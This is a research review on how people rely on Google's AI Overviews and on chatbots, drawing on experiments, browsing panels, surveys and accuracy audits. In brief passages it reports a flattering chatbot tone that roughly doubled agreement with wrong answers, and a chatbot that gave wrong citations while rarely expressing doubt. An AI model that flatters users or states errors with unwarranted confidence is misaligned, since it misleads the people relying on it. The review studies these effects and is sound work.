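*The Decision to Verify* tests the claim that people rely on chatbots even when the answers are easy to check. Its 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

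Eighty-two participants looked at websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots checked other sites less, and participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the answer was actually wrong made no measurable difference to how much they checked.

Visiting ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, but consulting another AI tool did. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a web search was quite likely to confirm the mistake. A search should help more when a question has a clear official answer.

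Tone may also matter. Half of the participants used a chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as participants who used a neutral chatbot. The effect was only just statistically significant, and tone had no clear effect on how many questions participants got right. If the effect is real, it is also a risk for AI Overviews, some of which now sound like a friendly chatbot.

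These two experiments can't show which placement leads to more reliance. In the chatbot experiment, 63 people, about 32%, never checked, and in the other, 36% opened no results below the wrong health overview. But the chatbot experiment used six trivia questions and paid for correct answers, while the other asked one health question and paid the same whatever people answered. The chatbot's answer was also on the screen from the start, so people saw it by default even though it was in a chat window.

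### Conversation compared with other formats

The best evidence that chatbots need the stricter standard comes from experiments on the conversational format itself. *The Decision to Verify* summarizes several:

- Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that information seems more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and that people are worse at spotting inaccuracies in it.
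- Si and colleagues (2024) had people check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. People worked faster with ChatGPT and were about as accurate overall, but did worse when its explanation was wrong.
- Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Bing's chatbot with its search engine on 24 tasks. People did no better with the chatbot but felt more successful.
- Mayerhofer and colleagues (2025) found that people who mainly used a chatbot were confident even when they were often wrong. Some said its answers "sounded reasonable".

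The finding by Anderl and colleagues is the most relevant because it concerns the effect of presenting information as a conversation. It suggests a plausible disadvantage of chatbots that a results page doesn't have. But an AI Overview is quite different from a Wikipedia article, because it answers the person's own question and Google has started to put a box for follow-up questions directly below it. The other three studies compare a chatbot with pages that people had to read and interpret themselves, so some of the difference may come from getting a ready-made answer, which an overview also provides. The wrong health overview also left people confident in their mistakes.

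In the third group of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the extension redirected all of 295 people's Google searches to AI Mode. Many of them removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per session, compared with 0.52 times per search for people using Google as usual. One session could contain several questions, so the difference per question was probably larger. This fits the view that people check answers less in a conversation.

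However, participants who were made to use AI Mode rated the quality of its information 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for ordinary Google. A conversational format evidently doesn't make people think highly of information when they are forced to use it. Annoyance at losing their usual search page may have lowered the ratings, but the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left. The result is still a reason to treat format and choice separately. A person who chooses to open a chatbot may trust it more than one who gets the same chatbot by default, in which case opt-in use would be riskier.

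### Citations, coaching and confidence marks

A company could also reduce the harm from errors by helping people notice them. The usual method is to link to sources, but links can have the opposite effect. In the experiment cited by Aral and colleagues, even wrong links raised trust, and links raised trust more among people who didn't work in technology. Few people click on the links in overviews, so for most readers a link may be mainly a sign that somebody has checked the answer.

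Bink and colleagues showed a third group the same wrong overview as the second, next to a chat assistant that coached people instead of answering the health question. The assistant asked how they might judge a source and suggested ways to check what they read. Of these 92 people, 52.2% answered correctly, 9 percentage points more than with the wrong overview alone, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

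Nearly everyone in the group used the assistant, for about three minutes on average, but only 42.4% then opened a search result. Coaching seems to have used up the time or patience they needed for checking. Several people complained that they wanted an answer instead of more questions. People like AI answers partly because they save effort, so any safeguard that takes several minutes is likely to fail with the people who need it most.

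Confidence highlighting, which marks parts of an answer by the system's confidence in them, requires much less effort from readers. Aral and colleagues report that it has reduced overreliance without slowing people down. They recommend it for AI search, along with badges on claims that reputable sources dispute. Highlighting could also help people focus their checking on the answers that need it, which participants in *The Decision to Verify* failed to do on their own.

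If highlighting uncertain text makes people less likely to act on wrong answers without putting them off right ones, a company can safely use a lower reliability threshold wherever the highlighting appears. However, highlighting depends on the system's confidence estimates, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. People might then find an error that isn't highlighted more convincing than if the system used no highlighting.

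An AI answer can leave people worse off than no answer, even when they can search the web. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty about medical questions. According to *The Decision to Verify*, participants who also searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. Uncertain wording and access to other sources did not make up for the AI's errors.

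### How to test the same wrong answer in both places

None of these experiments showed people the same wrong answer both as an overview and as a chatbot reply. An experiment that did could measure most of what the threshold calculation needs:

1. The researchers choose questions with known answers, some trivial and some about health or money. For each one, they write a right answer and a wrong answer of the same length, with the same links.
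2. They randomly assign people to a results page or a chatbot. In each place, a third of the people get the right answer, a third get the wrong one and a third get no AI answer. On the results page, the last group sees only links. In the chatbot, it sees a message that declines to answer.
3. Everyone can open links, ask follow-up questions or go to another website, as they could at home. They then make a decision that costs them money if it is wrong.
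4. The researchers compare how many people act on right answers (*a*) and wrong ones (*w*) in each place. The groups without an AI answer show how well people do with the fallback (*v*).

If 50% of people in one group and 60% in another act on a wrong answer, the experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six groups, it would need about 2,300 people, not many more than Xu and colleagues recruited. Testing trivial and serious questions separately would require about twice as many.

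Follow-up questions make these experiments harder to design. A real chatbot might correct itself when someone questions its answer, which would be an advantage of chat. Researchers who made the chatbot repeat its mistake would exaggerate the danger. They could test one version that can correct itself and one that repeats the mistake, then report how much the chance to ask again helps.

This design isolates the effect of placement but not of choice, because the researchers decide who uses the chatbot. To study choice, they could ask everyone which tool they would prefer for the question, then randomly assign half of them to that tool and half to the other. Among people given the chatbot, comparing those who wanted it with those who preferred search would show whether people who choose the chatbot are more trusting. Comparing people who had the same preference but were given different tools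 would show how much the tool itself affects their trust.

The groups without an AI answer may be the most important, because they show how well people do without one. Suppose that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that 90% of people act on right answers in both overviews and the chatbot, and that what they would use instead is worth half as much as a right answer. If 70% act on a wrong overview and 60% on a wrong chatbot reply, the company should tolerate an error rate of up to 5.6% for overviews and 6.3% for the chatbot. If 60% act on wrong answers in both products but chatbot users have no useful alternative, the limits are 6.3% for overviews and 14.3% for the chatbot. In this example, a moderate difference in how much people rely on the two products matters much less than a large difference in what they can do without them.

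## Browsing records and surveys of users

Experiments on AI answers mostly use questions or pages researchers chose. Browsing records show what people do with the pages they get in ordinary life, and surveys show what they think of those pages.

### A month of Google searches

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked throughout March 2025. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times, for 68,879 different searches. In April the researchers ran every search again to see whether it produced an AI Overview. About 18% did, compared with the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found a year later with trending searches. The researchers then looked at what each person did after visiting a results page.

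| Next action | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | About 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site not listed on the page. "Ended the browsing session" means only that the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so it includes people who switched to another app to read a message.

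Chapekis and colleagues say that they can't tell from their data whether overviews caused these differences. Google doesn't add overviews to searches at random. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier report on the same data, found that 8% of searches with one or two words produced an overview, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% of those beginning with words like "who" or "why". Someone who types "facebook" wants a link and will click it, while someone who asks when the clocks change may get the answer from the results page, with or without an AI overview.

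The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that included the length and form of each search and each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained, but other factors also mattered. On pages without an overview, the odds of ending the session were about 40% higher after a question than after other searches. A person one standard deviation more inclined to click than average had about five times the average odds of clicking, a much larger difference than the one associated with overviews.

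The gap was also smaller for longer searches phrased as questions. The model's estimates imply that when an overview appeared, the odds of a click were about half lower for a two-word search but only about a fifth lower for a ten-word question. The second figure is rough, because some of the estimates behind it could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that the average overstates the gap for full questions, which are the searches most likely to produce an overview.

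PPC Land reported that Google dismissed the study for using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The method has a weakness, but it doesn't obviously favor the researchers' conclusion. Results pages change, so some searches that showed an overview in March had none in April, and vice versa. If the resulting classification errors were random, they would make the gap look smaller than it was. Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment also found that overviews substantially reduce clicks.

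The gap between 8% and 15% is more trustworthy than either figure. Agarwal and Sen recorded about 0.6 clicks per search when their extension hid the overview, about four times the 15% that Chapekis and colleagues found for searches without one. Agarwal and Sen counted every click on an unpaid link, whereas Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page visited, and only if it matched a link collected weeks later. If the result someone clicked had dropped off the page by then, that person would seem to have left Google for an unrelated site. The panel's 8% therefore doesn't mean that people left the other 92% of overviews unchecked.

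### What a missing click means

Suppose three people search for how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and none of them clicks anything. The first reads a correct AI overview and has what she needed. The second reads an incorrect one, believes it and eats the rice. The third scrolls past the overview and reads the answer in the text under an ordinary link. Their browsing records are identical, but they count differently for the confidence threshold, because the first acts on a right answer, the second acts on a wrong one, and the third doesn't act on the AI answer at all.

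Search companies call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves satisfied without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's attempt to detect it. Trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included extra mobile sessions and sessions with several searches, which are harder to interpret, so these aren't the rates for search in general.

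Microsoft then trained software to predict the judges' verdicts from behavior alone. Hwang and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it identified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because calling every search a success would be right 82.4% of the time without ever finding a failure. The software's balanced accuracy was 0.75 overall and 0.68 for searches without a click, compared with 0.45 for Microsoft's previous rule on searches without a click.

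Software with a score of 0.68 still makes many mistakes. If it is equally good at spotting successes and failures, it would label about 512 of 1,000 searches without a click as successful, and about 150 of those would be failures, assuming the same split between successes and failures as in Microsoft's sample. That may be accurate enough to compare two versions of a search engine over millions of searches, but it is far too inaccurate to show whether a particular person got what they needed.

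The bigger problem is that the software infers success from behavior. It counts a search without a click as successful if the person spends time on the results page, doesn't scan far down it and doesn't rephrase the search in a way that suggests they are struggling. The person who believed the wrong answer about rice meets all three conditions. The judges also inferred success from behavior instead of asking the searchers, so they would probably have counted that session as a success unless they knew about rice. Even asking the searchers might not have helped, since people given a wrong health overview in the experiment by Bink and colleagues were as confident as people given ordinary links.

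A company that relied on this measure to decide where to show overviews could count its most convincing errors as successes. It would need to check the answers themselves to find those errors.

### Do people notice that an AI wrote it?

The consent argument is weaker if searchers know they are reading AI text, and surveys suggest that most Americans at least know such text exists. In August 2026, 77% of American adults told Pew that they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Another 9% weren't sure how often they see them, down from 13%. Eddy points out that summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both.

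The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, surveyed 12,217 people in six countries for its *Gen AI and News Report 2025*. It asked whether they had seen any "AI-generated answers" to their searches in the previous week. Overall, 54% said yes, 27% said no and 19% didn't know.

The French answers are a reason to be careful with such figures. In France, 29% said they had seen AI answers, although Google had about 89% of the search market and, as far as the institute knew, hadn't launched AI Overviews there. Some of these people may have used Bing or counted a chatbot as a search engine. Others probably mistook something else for an AI answer. A survey can't detect the opposite mistake, where people take an overview for a quotation from a website, because they will say they haven't seen an AI answer.

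Older people report seeing AI answers less often. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 American adults in April 2025. Among those who look up health information online, 49% of people aged 65 or over said they had seen an AI answer at the top of the results, compared with 75% of those aged 35 to 49. Older people may search differently, or they may see the same answers without recognizing them as AI. If they don't recognize them, the people who search most for illnesses of old age are also among the least likely to know when they are reading an AI answer.

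Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports the results of a February survey in which Americans were asked whether they ever read these summaries. Overall, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. Only 38% of people aged 65 or over said yes.

### How much people trust search summaries

About half of the people who have seen AI search answers say they trust them, but the share who distrust them depends on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them and 46% had little or none. The Reuters Institute asked, "Generally speaking, do you trust or distrust these answers?" and found that 50% trusted them and only 20% distrusted them. It also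 let people answer "neither", and between a quarter and a third did. Many of them would presumably have chosen "not much" in Pew's survey.

Few people strongly trust AI answers. In the Pew survey, only 6% trusted the summaries a lot. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people who look up health information online called AI-generated health information reliable, but most of them chose "somewhat reliable" and only 8% chose "very reliable".

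"Somewhat reliable" is a sensible description of a product that is usually right and sometimes wrong. But people who describe it that way may not be able to spot its errors, and that ability matters more for the threshold than their average level of trust.

### Search summaries and chatbots in the same survey

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey also covered chatbots, but its headline trust figures for chatbots and search summaries aren't directly comparable because they describe different groups. Among people who had seen an AI search answer, 50% said they trusted such answers. Among all respondents, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% Gemini, but those shares count the 27% who had never heard of ChatGPT and the 50% who had never heard of Gemini.

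Most of the difference disappears when both trust figures are calculated on the same basis. If 54% of people had seen AI search answers and half of those trusted them, then about 27% of everyone both saw and trusted them, almost the same as the 29% for ChatGPT. Alternatively, leaving out people who had never heard of ChatGPT raises its figure to about 40%. Some people who had heard of ChatGPT had never used it, so 40% may still understate trust among its users.

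The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of respondents in the institute's 2026 survey of 48 markets trusted news from AI chatbots. The figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 32% trusted news from search engines, but that question covered search engines as a whole, not their AI summaries.

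YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults, shows a larger gap. EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* reports that 28% of online searchers trusted information from AI, while 70% trusted search engines. This matters for the argument that Google vouches for what it puts first. If people treat an overview as a search result, they may give it some of the trust they place in search engines. If they treat it as AI, the label may remove most of that trust. The survey can't show which happens because it had no question about AI answers inside a search engine.

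The gap in trust between chatbot users and non-users is probably the most useful of these findings. People who distrust chatbots can avoid them, so the people who use them are more trusting. Overviews also reach people who distrust AI. That is unfair to those people in one sense, since they never asked for an overview, but they may also be less likely to believe a wrong one. Default exposure could therefore bring in more skeptical readers than opt-in use does, which would count against the thesis if it rests on overreliance. The evidence would be stronger if the surveys measured whether skeptics reject wrong answers more than right ones.

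### What people say they check

The surveys suggest that a lot of people check AI answers, while the browsing records suggest that hardly anyone does.

| Source | Who or what it measured | Measure of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an overview | Clicked one of its first three cited sources next | About 1% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | 6,766 people who had seen AI search answers | Say they always or often click through to the source | 33% |
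| Annenberg Public Policy Center | People who look up health information online | Say they always or often go on to websites or other resources | 65% |

The Reuters Institute describes its figures as broadly in line with the browsing data, but the match seems weaker than that. If people who say "always" or "often" clicked on only one overview in four, and saw as many overviews as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks on about 8% of overviews, eight times the recorded rate.

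Some of the difference between the surveys and the browsing records comes from exaggeration or bad memory. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the 2026 report, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they do, or may give the answer that sounds better. But the two measures also count different things, because the browsing study includes overviews for searches such as song lyrics and film times. A person who sees fifty overviews in a month and clicks a source only for the one about her medication has a recorded rate of 2%, but she can truthfully say that she always checks health answers.

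The browsing study also misses some kinds of checking. It doesn't count clicks on a fourth or later source, and it records a second search to confirm the answer as "continuing to search Google". It also doesn't record phone calls to a pharmacist. But counting all clicks as checks would overstate checking, because many people click to buy something or read more. Neither figure directly measures the share of errors that people catch.

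People who trust AI search answers report clicking the links more often than people who distrust them, which is surprising if links are mainly for checking. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of those who trusted the answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people use the links to learn more, or that people who click find that the answers match the sources and so come to trust them. Distrustful people may also ignore both the overview and its links. In a February 2025 YouGov poll of 1,167 American adults, 36% said they skip the summary for the ordinary results, 24% said they compare it with the links below and 17% said they check its sources. Only 10% of 2,208 American adults told Morning Consult in May 2025 that they rely on the summary alone.

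Among people who used chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original news, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette. The widely repeated figure of 4% is misleading because it is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of people in the markets concerned used chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports the 4% figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources" and compares it with 19% for search engines, which is also a share of everyone surveyed.

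Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say that they click to verify the news or learn about the source. The surveys alone therefore give little sign that chatbot users check less than people who see AI answers in search. But people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and their clicking is self-reported. A browsing panel that recorded the use of both products would be much better evidence.

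### Using answers that people know are imperfect

Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, interviewed twenty people who use AI to find news. All of them preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," Hagar says in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), but for most purposes they found that the convenience outweighed the flaws. In 53 separate interviews, the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation also found that people liked being able to tailor the information. Both groups are too small to represent news readers in general.

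This is decent evidence that some users accept a known risk of error, as the consent argument assumes. Hagar's participants also turned to established news outlets for high-stakes stories, which suggests that they adjust their reliance to the subject. A rule that withheld every answer less reliable than a newspaper would serve them poorly.

Less reassuringly, they judged answers by looking for familiar names such as CNN among the citations, often without opening the links. Some reasoned that because they trust CNN, they can trust an AI that cites it. That reasoning works only if the AI has reported CNN correctly. Knowing that AI answers are sometimes wrong doesn't help readers much if they decide an answer is right because it cites a good source. The interviews covered both chatbots and search summaries, so the problem isn't confined to either.

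### Would people turn it off?

YouGov's 2025 survey comes closest to measuring how many people would not want overviews. Only 21% thought AI summaries should be the default way for search engines to present results, though 51% of young men in cities did. The other 79% would not necessarily turn summaries off. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have objected to summaries replacing links but be happy to have both.

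In 2025, a smaller group, 28% of Americans who had seen AI summaries, told Pew they found them not too useful or not useful at all. Another 52% found them somewhat useful, and 20% found them very or extremely useful. People who get nothing from a feature are the most likely to want it removed, but even they may not bother to find the setting if they can scroll past in a second. A better survey question would describe a permanent off switch and ask people whether they would use it. Putting the switch on the results page and counting how many people use it would be better still.

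## Accuracy audits of search summaries and chatbots

People leave most AI Overviews without clicking a link, so how often the overviews are wrong is a central question. Because Google has not published comprehensive accuracy figures, outsiders have to enter searches themselves, save the answers and check them.

### The Oumi test

The best-known figures come from Oumi, a start-up that makes software for building AI models. The New York Times asked Oumi to test Google's AI overviews, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times's April 2026 report. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models. It did this in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct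 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

Some of the errors came from poor sources. An overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in May 1986, but the Wikipedia page the overview linked to gave both years. Other errors occurred even when the linked source was correct. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

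The Times also reported that the share of correct answers linking to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. This rise is based on much less data than the accuracy figures. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account of the test, shows that it comes from the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect overviews and sources in both rounds.

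| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers. The Times described them as shares of the correct answers, but those would be 42% and 60%. The 19-point increase from 37% to 56% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall in wrong answers on these 158 questions could be.

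Oumi also checked support on a larger set of 1,609 questions with Gemini 3. Of the overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained something unsupported, and 9% were wrong. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question asked, so an overview with the right date for the museum and a false detail about Marley's life would still count as correct.

### Google's objections

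Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

Google objects to the wrong answers in SimpleQA and prefers a version that it has checked itself, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. A 3-point difference is small compared with 91% accuracy, but it is a third of the 9% error rate, so the objection matters more than Webb suggests.

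The objection to AI grading is weaker for correctness than for support. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each overview matched a known answer, which is usually easier than answering the question. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, did the harder task of comparing every claim with the cited passages. Webb reports that a hand check of 25 accurate overviews found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At about three claims per overview, the check covered only about 75 claims, so it could easily have missed a type of error that occurs 2% or 3% of the time.

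Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Deep View that the objection about real searches was "somewhat valid". OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its older models had answered incorrectly, so SimpleQA is harder than ordinary trivia. In other ways it is easier than search, because every question has a single undisputed answer that never changes, which excludes breaking news and most requests for advice. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, Google displayed an overview denying his death directly above a headline about it. SimpleQA can't detect this kind of error, so it is hard to know whether 9% is too high or too low for searches in general.

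Oumi's method may also have included answers that Google doesn't usually show. If a search returned no overview, the software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. Google may withhold overviews on some of these searches because its confidence is low.

The Decoder points out that the test also didn't compare overviews with ordinary search results. The Times reports that in Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search. If those questions were about as hard as Oumi's, retrieving web pages removes roughly two thirds of the errors. A chatbot that doesn't search would then be much less reliable than an overview based on the same model, and the difference would come from search rather than from where the answer is displayed.

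### Comparing 98,020 claims with their sources

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used searches trending on Google in March and April 2026 to avoid trivia. Overviews appeared on 7,583 of their 55,393 searches. The table shows how many claims in those overviews received each of the five labels described earlier.

| Label | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Vague support | 4.4% |
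| Ambiguous, because the sources disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect, because a source contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted, because no source mentions the claim | 7.0% |

In total, 4.1% of claims conflicted with their sources and 7.0% were missing from them, so about 11% were unsupported. Xu and colleagues compared the claims with the cited pages rather than with the facts, so this figure is not an error rate. In the Times example, a claim that Marley's museum opened in 1986 would be true, but it would count as "ambiguous" if the cited page gave both 1986 and 1987.

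Some claims also looked unsupported because the software skipped the pages that supported them, on Facebook, YouTube and other social sites. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so the real rate is probably higher.

Weather claims were also hard to check. Google's overviews take temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, but the checking software often read the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. As a result, only 48% of claims about climate and weather counted as supported, though many of the rest were probably right when Google showed them.

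Other weaknesses could make 11% too low. In a sample of 100 overviews, the software missed about one fact in six. Two people also checked 20 claims with each label and found that the grader had been too generous with one "clear" claim and one "vague" one. If one in 20 "clear" claims were unsupported, the unsupported rate would rise by about 4 percentage points, but the sample is too small to tell whether that is the case.

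### Why 11% and more than half can both be right

Two audits of AI overviews reported different levels of support, mostly because one counted individual claims and the other counted whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of claims were supported, while Oumi found that more than half of correct answers were not fully supported. When whole overviews are counted, the results are closer. Only 41.9% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had support for every claim, and 39% of those in Oumi's audit were both correct and fully supported.

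The agreement is partly luck. Oumi divided each overview into about three claims and found 67% of claims supported. Xu and colleagues divided each overview into about 13 claims and found a higher share supported. An overview with more claims has more chances to contain an unsupported one, so the two differences roughly cancel out. Oumi also compared claims with the passages that Google's links highlight, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page, which is more lenient.

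A rule that required "85% support" would therefore be meaningless unless it specified whether to count claims or whole answers. In the trending searches, overviews would pass if claims were counted but fall more than 40 percentage points short if whole answers were.

### Better sources do not ensure better support

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using ratings of news sites by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of results. Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, that overviews cite less credible sites than ordinary search does, but they sorted sites into broad categories instead of using a continuous score.

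The overviews' advantage over ordinary links disappears near the top of the page, where people click most. On searches where both had a score, the top link averaged 0.78 and the overview's sources 0.74. Overviews look better than the page as a whole largely because social media posts and videos made up 14% of their sources, compared with half of the first-page links. About 40% of the overviews' sources and half of the ordinary links had no rating.

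Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether those sources supported its claims, so Google can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing better pages. The Yo-Yo Ma error, for example, occurred with a good source.

### How often overviews appear

An error rate describes only the overviews that Google shows. To estimate how many wrong answers people get, one also needs the activation rate, the share of searches with an overview. Published figures for 2026 range from 13.7% to 48%:

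| Source | Searches | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March and April | Trending in the United States | 13.7% |
| The same, without repeated searches | Trending in the United States | 16.0% |
| Similarweb, July | All searches in the United States | 43% |
| Semrush, July | All searches | 48% |

Liu gives the Similarweb figure, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives the Semrush figure. Semrush is another firm that tracks search results.

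Only 7.6% of the trending searches were questions. Questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The mix of questions and keywords can't explain the whole gap, because at those rates about 61% of all searches would have to be questions for 43% of searches to produce an overview. Growth probably explains part of the remainder, since Similarweb's figure was only 15% a year earlier.

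The wording of a question also affects whether an overview appears. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 84% of searches that began with "how" but only 48% of those that began with "who". News events also affect how often overviews appear. The rate reached 32% on the day the Artemis II mission launched.

Activation varied even more by topic:

| Topic | Searches with an overview | Overviews | Claims supported |
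|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% | 546 | 91.4% |
| Science | 39.9% | 622 | 91.8% |
| Health | 26.6% | 74 | 94.8% |
| Business and finance | 26.2% | 880 | 91.4% |
| Jobs and education | 17.1% | 43 | 76.9% |
| Politics | 7.5% | 162 | 93.7% |

The figure for jobs and education is low partly because it includes live updates about school closures. Without them, support rises to 87.7%.

Google says it holds back overviews on sensitive topics. The low rate of overviews for politics fits this, but they appeared for health searches at almost twice the average rate. Health overviews were also the best supported, which is the result a standard based on stakes is meant to produce. However, the sample includes only 74 health overviews, and it comes from trending searches, which differ from those people make about their own symptoms.

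Across the 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them. If Google withholds overviews where they would be least faithful to their sources, the effect is too small to see in this comparison.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times wrote that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation multiplies Google's searches by the error rate:

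1. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 571 million an hour.
2. If every search produced an overview and 9% were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong overviews an hour.
3. Not every search produces one, so the total has to be multiplied by the activation rate.

| Assumed activation rate | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
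| 50% | 26 million |
| 43% | 22 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million |

Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which matches the 50% row. The figure of "tens of millions" is correct if overviews appear on 43% of searches, but not if they appear on 13.7%.

These totals are estimates, not measurements, because they apply an error rate for trivia questions to searches that are mostly about other things. If overviews for ordinary searches were wrong 3% of the time, the total at 43% activation would be about 7 million. If they were wrong more often than overviews for trivia questions, for instance because of breaking news, the total would be higher than 22 million. The 43% is also an American figure, while the 5 trillion searches are worldwide.

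A better estimate of total errors would still be a poor guide to whether Google should withhold more answers, because it would leave out the correct ones. If overviews appear on 43% of searches and 91% of them are accurate, Google also shows about 223 million correct overviews an hour.

### Audits of chatbots

The largest audit of chatbots, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), reported a much worse headline figure. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in about 45% of them.

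Chatbots aren't necessarily five times as unreliable as overviews, because the journalists also marked down poor sourcing, which was a problem in 31% of answers. A press release from the EBU (2025) gives a lower figure, 20%, for the narrower category of major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If the four chatbots gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Google also uses Gemini models to write its overviews, so the gap between the 76% and Oumi's 9% shows how much an audit's method can affect its result.

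The questions came from the news, where facts change and sources disagree. The answers are also old, and the chatbots have new models now. The EBU report found improvement since an earlier BBC study but warned that the two weren't directly comparable. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

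In another much-quoted but narrower audit in early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the answers were incorrect more than 60% of the time, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT got 134 of its 200 answers wrong. It expressed doubt in only 15 of the 200 and never declined to answer.

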